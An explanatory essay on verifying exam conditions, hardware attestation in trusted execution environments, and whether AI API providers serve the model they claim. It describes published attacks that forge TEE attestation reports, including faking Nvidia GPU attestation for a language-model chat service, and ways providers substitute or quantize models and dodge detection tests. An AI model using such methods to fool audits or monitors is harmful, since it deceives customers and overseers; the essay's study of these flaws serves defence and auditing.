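The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, the admission test for most American law schools, announced in February 2026 that almost everyone would have to take it at a test centre from August. In *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, Krinsky, an LSAC executive, says the main reasons are that test centres deter cheating and that candidates there have fewer problems with technology and proctors. Krinsky adds that testing in centres is "not a panacea".

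LSAC sometimes withholds a score while it investigates a possible breach of the rules. Remote candidates made up about 40% of all test takers but accounted for most of these holds. LSAC doesn't give the exact share, but if it was just over half, a remote candidate was about 1.5 times as likely as one in a test centre to have a score held. If it was 80%, a remote candidate was six times as likely. A hold isn't a finding of guilt, and LSAC may have looked harder at remote tests. The larger share of holds therefore supports LSAC's claim that remote testing caused more suspicion and delay, but it is weaker evidence of how much more cheating there was.

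Organised cheating had also become a problem. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to companies that sold help with the remote test in mainland China, where LSAC suspended online testing after October 2025. Such a company can spend more on defeating the software than any one student could, and can sell the same method to many students.

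Some candidates can still take the LSAT remotely, including those who need accommodations that a centre can't provide and those who live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from one. They are subject to extra security measures and watched by a live human proctor. LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) reports that 99.7% of domestic candidates in November 2025 lived within three hours of a centre, and 93% within one hour. LSAC could therefore drop the weaker form of supervision with fairly little disruption. ACCA has students in many more countries and still relies on remote exams wherever it has no centre, so an employer comparing two ACCA certificates may not know which kind of exam each holder took.

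### Records of how a document grew

A dissertation takes too long to write in an exam hall, so some schools ask for evidence of how it was written. A word processor that saves earlier versions can show that an essay grew from notes to a draft over two weeks. More specialised software, such as *Humanly*, logs each keystroke, pause and deletion. These records are a form of environment attestation in which the software company vouches for what happened in the document.

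A record of the writing process can greatly help a student who is falsely accused of using AI. She can't rebut a score from an AI-text detector, but she can show a teacher the paragraph she struggled with on Tuesday and the version she replaced it with on Thursday. The teacher can then ask her about those changes.

A keystroke log shows that someone typed the words, but not where the words came from. Even an honest company can't tell from the log whether the student had a second screen or a person sitting next to her. It also can't distinguish a student who typed her own sentences from one who retyped somebody else's, unless the two leave different patterns of pauses and revisions.

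Some companies now sell software that imitates those patterns. Constantin, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that TikTok and YouTube are full of tutorials promoting tools that make a finished essay look as if it was written in a real session. These tools make drafting records weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose 95% of honest students and 20% of those who cheated can show a plausible history of drafts. Such a history then multiplies the odds that a student was honest by 4.75. If imitation tools let 80% of cheats produce one, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

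A missing record would then be more informative than an existing one, but easy to misread, because a student may have written by hand, worked offline, or drafted in one program and pasted the text into another. Asking everyone to use the same logging software from the start avoids that confusion, but it means recording students at home for weeks when a log can only partly establish how the work was produced.

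### When the test centre cheats

Whether an exam certificate accurately describes the conditions of the exam depends on the people who ran it. In Britain, a scandal over the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC) began with corrupt test centres and grew into a long dispute over how to identify who had cheated. The American company Educational Testing Service (ETS) owned the test, and other organisations ran the centres. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, accepted the results as proof that foreign students spoke enough English for a visa.

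In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama broadcast undercover footage from two London test centres. It showed stand-ins taking the test for candidates, and a supervisor reading out answers to a roomful of people. The candidates had turned up, the centre had official approval, and staff were in the room, so the certificates would have looked normal to the Home Office. By 2019, courts had convicted 25 people for their part in the fraud.

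ETS had kept recordings of the speaking tests, so it switched from certifying the conditions to inspecting the output. Software compared the recordings to find the same voice under different candidates' names, which would suggest a professional stand-in. Two trained listeners then checked each match. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, reported the results in its *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019). Of about 58,000 tests taken in Britain between 2011 and 2014, ETS classed 58% as invalid, meaning it believed a stand-in had spoken. It classed another 39% as questionable, largely because of irregularities at the centre, and did not treat the remaining 3% or so as suspect.

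The Home Office began cancelling visas without first getting an independent expert to check the voice evidence. By 2019 it had forcibly removed about 2,500 people, and some 7,200 others had left after it warned them they faced detention and removal. Many students could appeal only after leaving the country. The Court of Appeal held in *Ahsan* (2017) that an appeal from abroad was not an adequate remedy for people who needed to give evidence in person about whether they had cheated.

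Judges disagreed over the voice evidence. In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, found "multiple frailties and shortcomings" in the evidence and ruled for two students. The Home Office had by then consulted Peter French, a forensic speech expert, who estimated that the two-stage process wrongly matched far fewer than 1% of voices. In *DK and RK* (2022), after hearing more evidence, the tribunal decided the Home Office's case was strong enough to require an answer from anyone whose test ETS had attributed to a stand-in.

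That later ruling makes it likely that most of the people with invalid results had cheated. But even a very accurate process would have accused some innocent people. If 25,000 of the tests were honest and the error rate was 1%, ETS would have wrongly matched 250 of them, and the Home Office's files would not have distinguished the people who took those tests from the people who cheated.

Matching voices also can't show how a recording came to be under a particular name. If the recording under a student's name contains someone else's voice, she may have paid a stand-in, or a dishonest centre may have substituted the recording without telling her. The centre would have needed a reason to do that, and the tribunal in 2022 wasn't persuaded that such substitutions were common. Still, the students were relying on records that had passed through centres already known for fraud. For the 39% with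 questionable results, ETS doubted the tests mostly because of where the students had sat them.

By March 2019, students had won about 3,600 of 12,500 appeals. Some won without being found innocent of cheating, so the number of innocent people is unknown. The National Audit Office thought that many candidates probably had cheated, but that some people who hadn't might have lost their visas and course fees. ETS's centres had certified conditions that didn't exist, and the government then treated an inspection of the output as more reliable than anyone had yet shown it to be. Interviewing tens of thousands of people would have been slow and expensive, but would have given innocent students an early chance to show they could speak English.

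Fraud can also happen after an exam ends. *Can the Scores Be Trusted?* (2026), from the Law School Academic Support Blog, reports that in November Arkansas prosecutors charged the former head of the office that oversees the state's bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, with 65 counts of tampering with public records. She is accused of moving points from some candidates to others between 2020 and 2025 and deleting files to hide it. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. If they are, the certificates were wrong even though the proctors may have done their job properly.

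### Do exams test the right skills?

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and even a perfectly supervised exam can fail to do that. Historians, engineers and lawyers spend weeks on a problem, look things up, revise their work and increasingly use AI. A student who writes quickly and remembers a lot may do well in a three-hour exam but badly at this kind of work.

This objection became prominent in England in November 2026, after the Office for Students (OfS), which regulates English universities, published research with Advance HE, a body that works on university teaching. The OfS's *Making AI work for students* (2026) draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. It concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge and skills being tested, and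 that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student followed their AI policy. It therefore argues that secure assessments that prevent AI use will "often be the most effective".

Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) reports that Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, considers in-person exams a poor test of students' skills. Coate has a good point about what exams measure, but an essay that a model wrote measures the student's skills even less well, however realistic the assignment. An employer who wants to know whether a graduate can do research learns little from a research project that the graduate may not have done.

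The regulator's position is also less strict than some of the coverage suggested. It counts presentations and other work in controlled conditions as secure, and it says that realistic assignments in which students use AI will often be good if teachers design them carefully. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, likewise argues that schools can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework. Students can still learn from essays and get comments on them even if a supervised test decides the grade. Serrano plans a similar approach, in which weekly homework won't count toward the final grade. Students would then earn no marks by cheating on homework, but they would also have one less reason to do the homework.

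Debbie McVitty, editor of the higher education website Wonkhe, thinks the regulator is right to hold universities responsible but finds most of its conclusions fairly obvious. In *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (2026), she points out that universities are short of money and would benefit more from being told how to change their assessments than from being told to change them. The research also consists of conversations, so it shows what staff and students believe is happening rather than how often students submit AI work. The grades from Texas and the marks at Brown are better evidence that the problem is large.

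Oral examinations on submitted work keep the long assignment and add a supervised conversation about it. Fortune (2026) describes a teacher at the University of Pennsylvania named Hammer, who forbids AI in writing assignments but tells students that she can't enforce the ban. They must defend their papers face to face, which she expects to be very stressful for anyone who didn't write their own. Hammer is less concerned with catching cheats than with students losing skills and creativity. Preparing to answer questions makes them think about what they have handed in.

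A student who let a model write her paper and then studied it might still answer every question about it. That may be acceptable in a history course, where the teacher mainly cares whether she understands the causes of a war, but it isn't in a writing course, where she was supposed to learn to write the sentences herself.

Oral exams have drawbacks that written ones don't. A nervous student may know more than she manages to say, and the examiner can't mark her anonymously. Oral exams also take a lot of time. Questioning each of the 86 students who took Serrano's midterm for 15 minutes would have taken more than 21 hours.

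## Hardware that reports which program it is running

A company that rents a computer in someone else's data centre can ask the owner which program is running, but the owner controls the machine and could lie. With remote attestation, the processor sends the company a signed report identifying the program, and the owner shouldn't be able to forge that report.

These reports come from trusted execution environments (TEEs), the parts of a processor that shield a running program from the computer's owner. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. A TEE hides the data from the rest of the machine while the program runs. It also separates jobs that a customer would otherwise have to leave to one company. For example, Microsoft may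 run the chip while Intel secures it and the customer controls the data.

Intel makes two kinds of TEE. SGX protects a single program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. AMD's equivalent of TDX is called SEV-SNP.

### A hospital rents a server

Suppose a hospital wants to run a program that looks for tumours in patients' scans. It rents an AMD server from a cloud company but doesn't want the cloud's administrators to see the scans. So it uploads them in encrypted form and holds back the key until it knows that the right program is running. Based on the account of AMD's procedure by Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, the exchange could go like this:

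1. The software company that wrote the program publishes its measurement, a hash of what the virtual machine's memory should contain when it starts. Changing one bit of the program would give a completely different hash.
2. The hospital sends the rented machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The cloud loads the program. A small security processor inside the AMD chip, which runs AMD's own firmware, computes the hash of what the cloud actually loaded.
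4. The program creates a new pair of encryption keys and gives the security processor a fingerprint of the public key and the nonce. The security processor puts this into a report with the measurement and its own firmware version, then signs the report with a key unique to that chip.
5. A verifier checks the signature. AMD supplies a certificate for the chip's key, and a chain of signatures connects that certificate to AMD's root key, which the hospital stored in advance as its trust anchor. The verifier then compares the report with the values it expects.
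6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the key to the scans with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program can decrypt it.

The comparison in step 5 is simple. If a correctly signed report contains measurement m, firmware version v and nonce n, the verifier accepts it only if

m = m\*, v ≥ v_min and n = n₀

Here m\* is the published measurement, v_min is the oldest firmware the hospital will accept, and n₀ is the nonce it sent. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues give each party to such an exchange a role:

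| Role | In the example | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The rented AMD machine | The signed report |
| Endorser | AMD | A certificate that the signing key belongs to a genuine AMD chip |
| Reference value provider | The software company | The expected measurement |
| Verifier | Checking software on the hospital's own computer | A judgment on whether the report meets the conditions |
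| Relying party | The hospital | The decision to release the key |

One organisation can have several roles, and some combinations are better than others. Microsoft, for instance, offers to check the reports from its own cloud and give customers a signed result. This saves customers work, but those who distrust Microsoft must still rely on its signature.

The nonce stops the cloud from replaying last month's report. But as Birkholz and colleagues point out, it shows only that the machine signed the report after receiving the nonce, and the measurement inside may be much older. On AMD machines, the measurement covers what the cloud loaded at launch. If someone later exploits a bug to take over the program, the measurement stays the same.

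### What a valid report establishes

If the chip works as designed and nobody has stolen a signing key, a valid report shows that a genuine AMD processor, with firmware of a stated version, loaded exactly this code. If an administrator secretly substituted a program that saved copies of the scans, the measurement would be different and the hospital would withhold its key.

The report doesn't show whether the code is any good, and that can be hard to find out even for a customer willing to try. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review of the big clouds' offerings by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes the firmware that starts protected virtual machines on Google's cloud. Google publishes this firmware and signs its measurements but doesn't publish the source code. A customer can confirm that the machine started with the firmware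 Google intended, but can't easily find out what that firmware does. Microsoft has published the source code for a similar layer of its cloud, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from it.

The report also does not show that the program's inputs are true. If a clinic uploads one patient's scan under another patient's name, the program will run correctly on the wrong person's scan, and the report will still be valid.

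The report also leaves out where the machine is. A server in a guarded data centre and one with the same kind of chip in somebody's garage can produce equally valid reports. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, call this a blind spot, because a customer who uses a service only over the internet cannot independently learn who could open the server's case.

All this depends on the signing key staying secret. The manufacturer has to protect the key inside the chip, the factory process that put it there, and the keys that secure that process. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that this is recursive, like the regress of inspectors who vouch for inspectors.

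### What researchers broke

In little more than half a year, researchers published several ways to defeat these protections:

| Attack | Published | What the attacker needs | Result | Manufacturer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical access | Broke SGX on older Intel servers, and WireTap yielded a key for forging reports | Outside Intel's threat model |
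| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Keys for forging reports from fully updated Intel servers, and secrets from protected AMD machines | Outside the threat model of both Intel and AMD |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host's software | Forged AMD reports and access to protected memory | AMD released fixes |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | Control of the host's software | Forged reports for any firmware version on AMD's first SEV-SNP chips | AMD saw no need for action |

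The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) mattered so much partly because it was cheap. It took less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it secondhand, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The Intel machines the researchers attacked had the status "UpToDate", which is supposed to mean that the customer has nothing to worry about. With a key from one such machine, they could use any computer to sign false reports.

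They could also pass Nvidia's attestation for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, while running their work with no protection. One program they tested this way was a chat interface for a language model. A user who checked the attestation before typing something private would have found nothing wrong, even though the machine's owner could have read every word.

Chuang and colleagues recovered secret keys belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers. An attack like this exposes data the customer is paying to keep secret, even if the attacker never forges a report.

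An attacker can take the key from a server they bought themselves, without entering the hospital's data centre. If the hospital accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip, the attacker can then use that one key to produce a valid report for a machine that protects nothing. Guards at the data centre can't prevent this unless the hospital also checks that the report comes from a machine they are guarding.

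### Which attacks the manufacturers promise to stop

A threat model is a list of the attackers that a product should withstand. Intel's and AMD's threat models include an attacker who controls all of the host's software. Both companies also encrypt memory so that someone who removes a memory chip can't simply read it, but they exclude an attacker who tampers with the hardware while it runs.

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) treats the new attack as out of scope, as the company had treated WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and doesn't plan to provide a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption in current processors with an update, so the weakness will probably remain for as long as the servers are in use.

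The attacks need physical access, but Schneier writes that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers can reply that their documents never promised such protection, which seems to be true. Many customers thought they were buying it anyway, because a product that keeps secrets from a cloud provider sounds as if it also protects against someone with physical access to the machines.

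According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released updates in December 2025 against a different attack that also needs physical access, even though it still considered the attack outside its threat model. AMD may therefore fix more than it promises to, but customers can't rely on that.

Excluding physical attacks may be acceptable for the hospital, since it rents from a large company with a great deal to lose. It is much less acceptable when the machine's owner is the one under suspicion, because every owner has physical access. Some blockchain networks faced this problem because they let strangers' computers join and handle confidential data as long as each one presented a valid report. One of them, Secret Network, shared a single master key among all the machines that validated its transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker could use one machine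 to obtain that key and with it the network's confidential data.

The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network. They recommended that such networks require some permission beyond a valid report before trusting a newcomer. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had such controls or added them.

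### Fabricked and the value of a patch

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that requires control of the host's software but no physical access to the hardware. SEV-SNP is meant to stop this kind of attacker. The attack made it possible to read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and to forge its attestation report.

They told AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for four series of server processors and the lowest firmware version a verifier should accept for each. AMD released all the fixes between late November and mid-December, about four months before the public announcement. The hospital can raise v_min to the listed version and refuse machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. This is one of the better features of remote attestation, because a customer normally has to trust that a cloud company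 has updated its servers. But no setting of v_min would have helped before the fix existed, because even a fully updated machine could produce a forged report.

AMD scored the flaw 5.9 out of 10 for severity. The scoring system gives a flaw a lower score if the attacker must already be an administrator of the machine. That makes sense for an ordinary server, where an administrator can already read everything. For a customer who bought SEV-SNP to keep administrators out, the flaw is probably more serious than its score.

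Raising v_min works only if old, flawed firmware can't pretend to be new. AMD tries to guarantee this with a chain of hashes. Each chip contains a secret root seed, which can be called s₂₅₅, and computes the other seeds from it in order:

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

In simplified form, firmware of version v receives the seed s_v and derives its signing key from it. A hash is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so version 20 can hash its own seed to get the seed for version 19 but can't compute the one for version 21. Someone who takes over version 20 therefore can't sign a report as version 21. But anyone who learns s₂₅₅ can compute every seed in the chain and sign as any version.

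Shen and Qin used software alone to obtain the root seed of Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. They quote AMD's reply that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack builds on an older flaw that AMD had already disclosed. The attack does build on that flaw, but this isn't a very good answer. AMD introduced the chain of seeds to prevent flaws in old firmware from endangering newer versions, and it failed to do so here.

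Milan is also one of the generations for which AMD released a Fabricked fix. A verifier can require the fixed version on those chips, but someone who has extracted a chip's root seed can sign a report listing that version whether or not the chip is running it.

### Proving where the machine is

After TEE.fail, several projects turned to proving where a machine is, which attestation reports don't include. This approach is called Proof of Cloud. A verifier asks for the processor's usual report and for evidence that the processor belongs to a known data centre, where guards and locked doors should prevent the attacks that the chip can't.

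Rezabek and colleagues propose one way to do this. Many servers contain a separate security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module, that records what the machine loads as it starts. The cloud company certifies this chip, and Intel certifies the processor. Both keep measurements of the same virtual machine, so a verifier can check that the two records agree and come from the same physical computer. The researchers built a working version on Google's cloud. Several of them work at Flashbots, a company behind one of the services that TEE.fail affected, so they have a practical interest in a solution.

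Intel's own design, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, is simpler. Each processor has an identifier that appears in its reports. The cloud company signs a statement that the processor with this identifier is in its inventory, and the hospital checks that the identifiers match. If the owner resets the processor, it gets a new identifier and the old statement no longer applies. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note in *Mind the Gap* that Intel's design doesn't check the host's software, while the Flashbots design can.

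A group of blockchain projects has started by sending human witnesses to verify in person that a particular provider controls a particular machine. The provider doesn't have to sign anything, but a witness has to check each processor separately, which would be hard to do for a large cloud.

The Ritual employee's 2026 review found that the big clouds differed a good deal. Microsoft's attestation included a signature showing that the machine was in its cloud. Amazon signed the reports for its Nitro system itself, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Google's reports for virtual machines protected by Intel's or AMD's technology had no signature showing that the machine was in Google's cloud, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on a suitable server at home and get a report that looked as if it came from Google. Google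 was reportedly working on this, and Intel hadn't yet released the tools for its own design.

### One more party to trust

One objection to Proof of Cloud is that it requires customers to trust the kind of company that TEEs were supposed to free them from trusting. One reader of the Ritual employee's review summed this up as "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?", referring to the clouds of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The employee concedes in the review that "using endorsements means trusting the endorser", but replied to the reader that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, and that a large cloud's custody of the machine addresses this failure.

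That reply is mostly convincing. The hospital was already relying on the data centre, knowingly or not, to keep people with $1,000 of equipment away from its server. With Proof of Cloud, the hospital knows which company it is relying on. Forgery is also harder, because a false report has to pass two checks instead of one. But the company that signs the second statement can refuse to sign, and so decides who may take part. This matters little to the hospital, but a network designed to let anyone join loses its most important feature.

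The case for trusting the data centre depends largely on reputation. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company caught tampering with its own machines would lose far more in future business than it could gain. This is plausible for the company as a whole, but less so for an underpaid technician or when a single secret is very valuable.

Governments are another difficulty. The Ritual employee points out that American authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters require the recipient to hand over records and can forbid it to tell the customer. It is less clear that such a letter could force a cloud company to tamper with a server, which goes well beyond handing over records. But a customer worried about the government of the country where the server is located shouldn't expect Proof of Cloud to help.

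The provider's records can also be wrong. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge that a dishonest operator could remove a machine from the data centre after the provider has endorsed it. The machine would keep producing valid evidence that it was in the data centre until the endorsement expired or someone corrected the records. Researchers hope to build chips that resist physical attack well enough to make these endorsements unnecessary, but that is years away.

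### Who can still rely on a report

Remote attestation still works well for a customer who distrusts a cloud's software or administrators but accepts its physical security. The hospital, for example, worries about a curious administrator or a hacker who takes over the host. Neither can get at the scans without breaking the chip's protection through software, and the manufacturer usually fixes such flaws when researchers find them. The hospital does have to keep v_min up to date, and it should check that the report comes from a machine in the right data centre. It also has to accept that a technician who can open the server's case is a greater risk than an administrator without physical access.

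An organisation that checks its own servers can protect itself even better. Birkholz and colleagues note that it can treat machines on its own premises as trusted and store their individual keys, instead of accepting every chip the manufacturer ever made. A key stolen from someone else's server then can't be used to deceive it. Chuang and colleagues also mention lists of approved processors as a stricter alternative to checking the location.

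Customers who need a correct result but not secrecy can instead run the same program with several operators and compare the answers. If each of three operators independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest, and an honest operator's answer would expose a false one. Adding operators makes the result more reliable but also raises the risk of a leak. If all three hold the same secret, there is a 27% chance that at least one is dishonest and could leak it.

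Customers who suspect the machine's owner have the weakest protection. A regulator who wanted to know which program an AI company had run in its own data centre would be in this position. Proof of Cloud wouldn't help much, because the company under suspicion would also be certifying where the servers were and who could open them. The regulator would need someone other than the company to guard the hardware.

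## Checking which AI model answered and under what rules

Unlike a regulator, an ordinary customer usually can't demand access to an AI company's machines. Customers typically send requests through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and pay for the model they name, but they receive only an answer and a bill. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes the model names in these services as claims rather than attestations. Smaller models cost less to run, so a provider could charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one.

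Researchers have tried both looking for signs of the wrong model in the answers and having the hardware report what it ran. Most of this work concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the billions of numbers (weights) that determine how the model behaves. Any company with enough hardware can sell access to such a model, and a sceptical customer can get a genuine copy for comparison.

### Comparing answers with a genuine copy

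In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published a statistical test called Model Equality Testing. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a genuine copy, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, meaning a word or piece of a word. If A is the average number of matches between two answers, the test computes

A(genuine, genuine) + A(provider, provider) − 2 × A(genuine, provider)

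The test adds the average overlap between answers within each source, then subtracts twice the average overlap between answers from different sources. If both sources run the same model in the same way, the result should be close to zero. If two answers from the same source share 12 tokens on average, but answers from different sources share only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 could be luck, the tester shuffles the labels "genuine" and "provider" many times and recalculates. Gao and her colleagues found that 11 of 31 services selling Meta's Llama models gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's own weights.

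Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for substitutions that such methods miss. One is quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that it runs more cheaply. Their classifiers, trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy, were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Gao's test did better with large models, but not when the provider mixed answers from the original and the quantized copy. When 20% of answers came from the quantized copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest one.

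Asking the model its name doesn't help either, because a quantized copy gives the same name and a provider can add a hidden instruction to give a false one. Customers may not lose much from quantization, but the loss varies by model. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. The 8-billion-parameter version lost more, falling from 20% to 15% on a mathematics test. Later work was more successful at detecting quantization. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that requests for random sequences can expose a lower-precision copy, depending on the model.

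Differences between honest providers are a larger problem. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists context limits, safety wrappers and quantization among the things that vary between companies selling the same model. Some companies also add text to the customer's message. *AgentProv* (2026) compared how many tokens 75 services charged for with how many the message should have needed, and identified nine services that appeared to add hidden text, though five of them added only one token. Added instructions made Gao's test reject honest models 67% of the time.

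*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. Its method runs each answer through a genuine copy of the model and measures how surprising each token is. If token t has surprise sₜ, and the model's own choices at that point would have average surprise Hₜ and variance σₜ², the answer's score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Most legitimate settings shift the scores of all the answers together. The method first corrects for this by adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the genuine model's scores followed a bell curve, only about one in 740 would. They don't follow one exactly, so the method sets its alarm threshold by running the genuine model under many legitimate settings.

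On 26 apparently honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of 200 answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Gao's test, which the company adapted and recalibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, detected none of the substitutions at that rate. But in one setting, the new method almost never detected when the previous release of a Qwen model replaced the current one, even in a quarter of the answers. This is a serious weakness, because a provider who wanted to cheat would probably pick a closely related model.

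### Two audits in 2026

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked a simpler question, which is which known model a service most resembles. The method uses one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few answers, but some have odd habits, such as saying "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. If a model gave an answer n times in N tries, and the models together gave V − 1 different answers, the method estimates the probability of that answer as

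(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

Suppose V is 20, and model A said "petrichor" six times out of eight while model B never did. The estimated probabilities are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so a service running A is 61 times as likely to say "petrichor" as one running B. Multiplying such estimates over 40 questions picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials.

In October 2026 Parikh applied this to 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. The audit cost $7.20 and matched 92 of the services to the model each claimed to sell. One of the others behaved like the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unresolved.

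The fourth claimed to sell Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Google's Gemma 4. It called itself Gemma 4, which is weak evidence, but its billing was stronger evidence because different model families split text into tokens differently. For three test messages, the service charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly what Gemma 4 uses, while Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release and didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and within days it no longer listed the service. On the day of the audit, four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick on OpenRouter had come back with Gemma's token counts, so the substitution probably affected many customers who had never chosen that provider.

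Parikh's 4 mismatches in 96 can't be compared directly with Gao's 11 in 31, because the two tests measure different things. Parikh also tested for any difference from other providers of the same model. That test flagged 22 services, but 18 of them still resembled the claimed model more than any other. Most of Gao's mismatches may likewise have come from unusual settings.

Customers of less reputable sellers seem to fare worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers and couldn't verify who operated 15 of them. Three services offered eight models each, and a fingerprinting test matched 11 of those 24 offerings to a model other than the one advertised. Two services selling GPT-5, for instance,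 gave answers closest to those of a small open-weight model.

In a trial with known substitutions, the fingerprinting test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of dishonest ones. At that 3% rate, false alarms would explain only about one of the 11 matches, but the trial covered just three pairs of models. Four of the 11 matches were to a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that switch, so some of these may be careless routing or test errors. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a claim about which model is running but doesn't prove it or establish intent.

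In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the fingerprinting test identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody has established the cause. A customer who wanted medical answers would have learned more by checking the answers than by checking which model gave them.

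### Running the request again

A customer with a genuine copy could also rerun a request and see whether the same words come out. This is harder than it sounds because models choose words partly at random. At each step the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. Many systems then add random noise gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, and pick the token with the highest total:

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The noise comes from a seed, a starting number for the random number generator. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise and should pick the same token.

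*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 98% of the provider's tokens usually match the verifier's, with a range of 95% to nearly 100% across honest set-ups. The rest differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two candidate tokens have totals of 7.31 and 7.30, a rounding difference can change which one is higher, and every later token may then change. The verifier therefore feeds the provider's answer into the model and checks each token given the ones before it, so that one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

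A high match rate can still mislead. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because in most places only one word is likely. A heavily quantized model matched on 92% or 93%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far the provider's token scored below the verifier's choice. A gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, while a gap of 3 is suspicious. Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps separated heavily quantized models from those run as claimed almost perfectly, although milder changes took thousands of tokens to detect. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the model can process all the words at once.

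Identical hardware can eliminate rounding differences. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs matched exactly across two machines with the same type of GPU and specially prepared software. Small differences returned when one machine had an older type of GPU.

The verifier needs the model's weights to calculate the scores ℓᵢ. Customers can therefore check open-weight models this way, but only the developer or someone it trusts could check a closed model like GPT-5. The provider must also accept a seed and reveal how it picks tokens. Customers can avoid these requirements by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, but a dishonest provider could then run the right model only for temperature-zero requests.

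In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the zero-temperature version on five companies selling Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and SiliconFlow served something close to what they advertised. The other three differed more, but at least two of them formatted prompts in an older way, which probably explains much of the difference.

In principle, a provider could instead send a mathematical proof that it ran the right model, much as Necula's programs came with a proof that they were safe. Such proofs can keep the model's weights secret. But one system took about 800 seconds to prove each token for a fairly small model, and at that rate a 2,000-token answer would take more than two weeks.

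### A safety test inside a TEE

A TEE can report which model it has loaded without revealing the weights. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against substitution. They ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia GPU and found that the protection reduced tokens per second by less than 3% when the server was busy and by 15% when it handled one request at a time. However, the provider has to agree to use a TEE, and since it may own the machine, it could attack the TEE physically.

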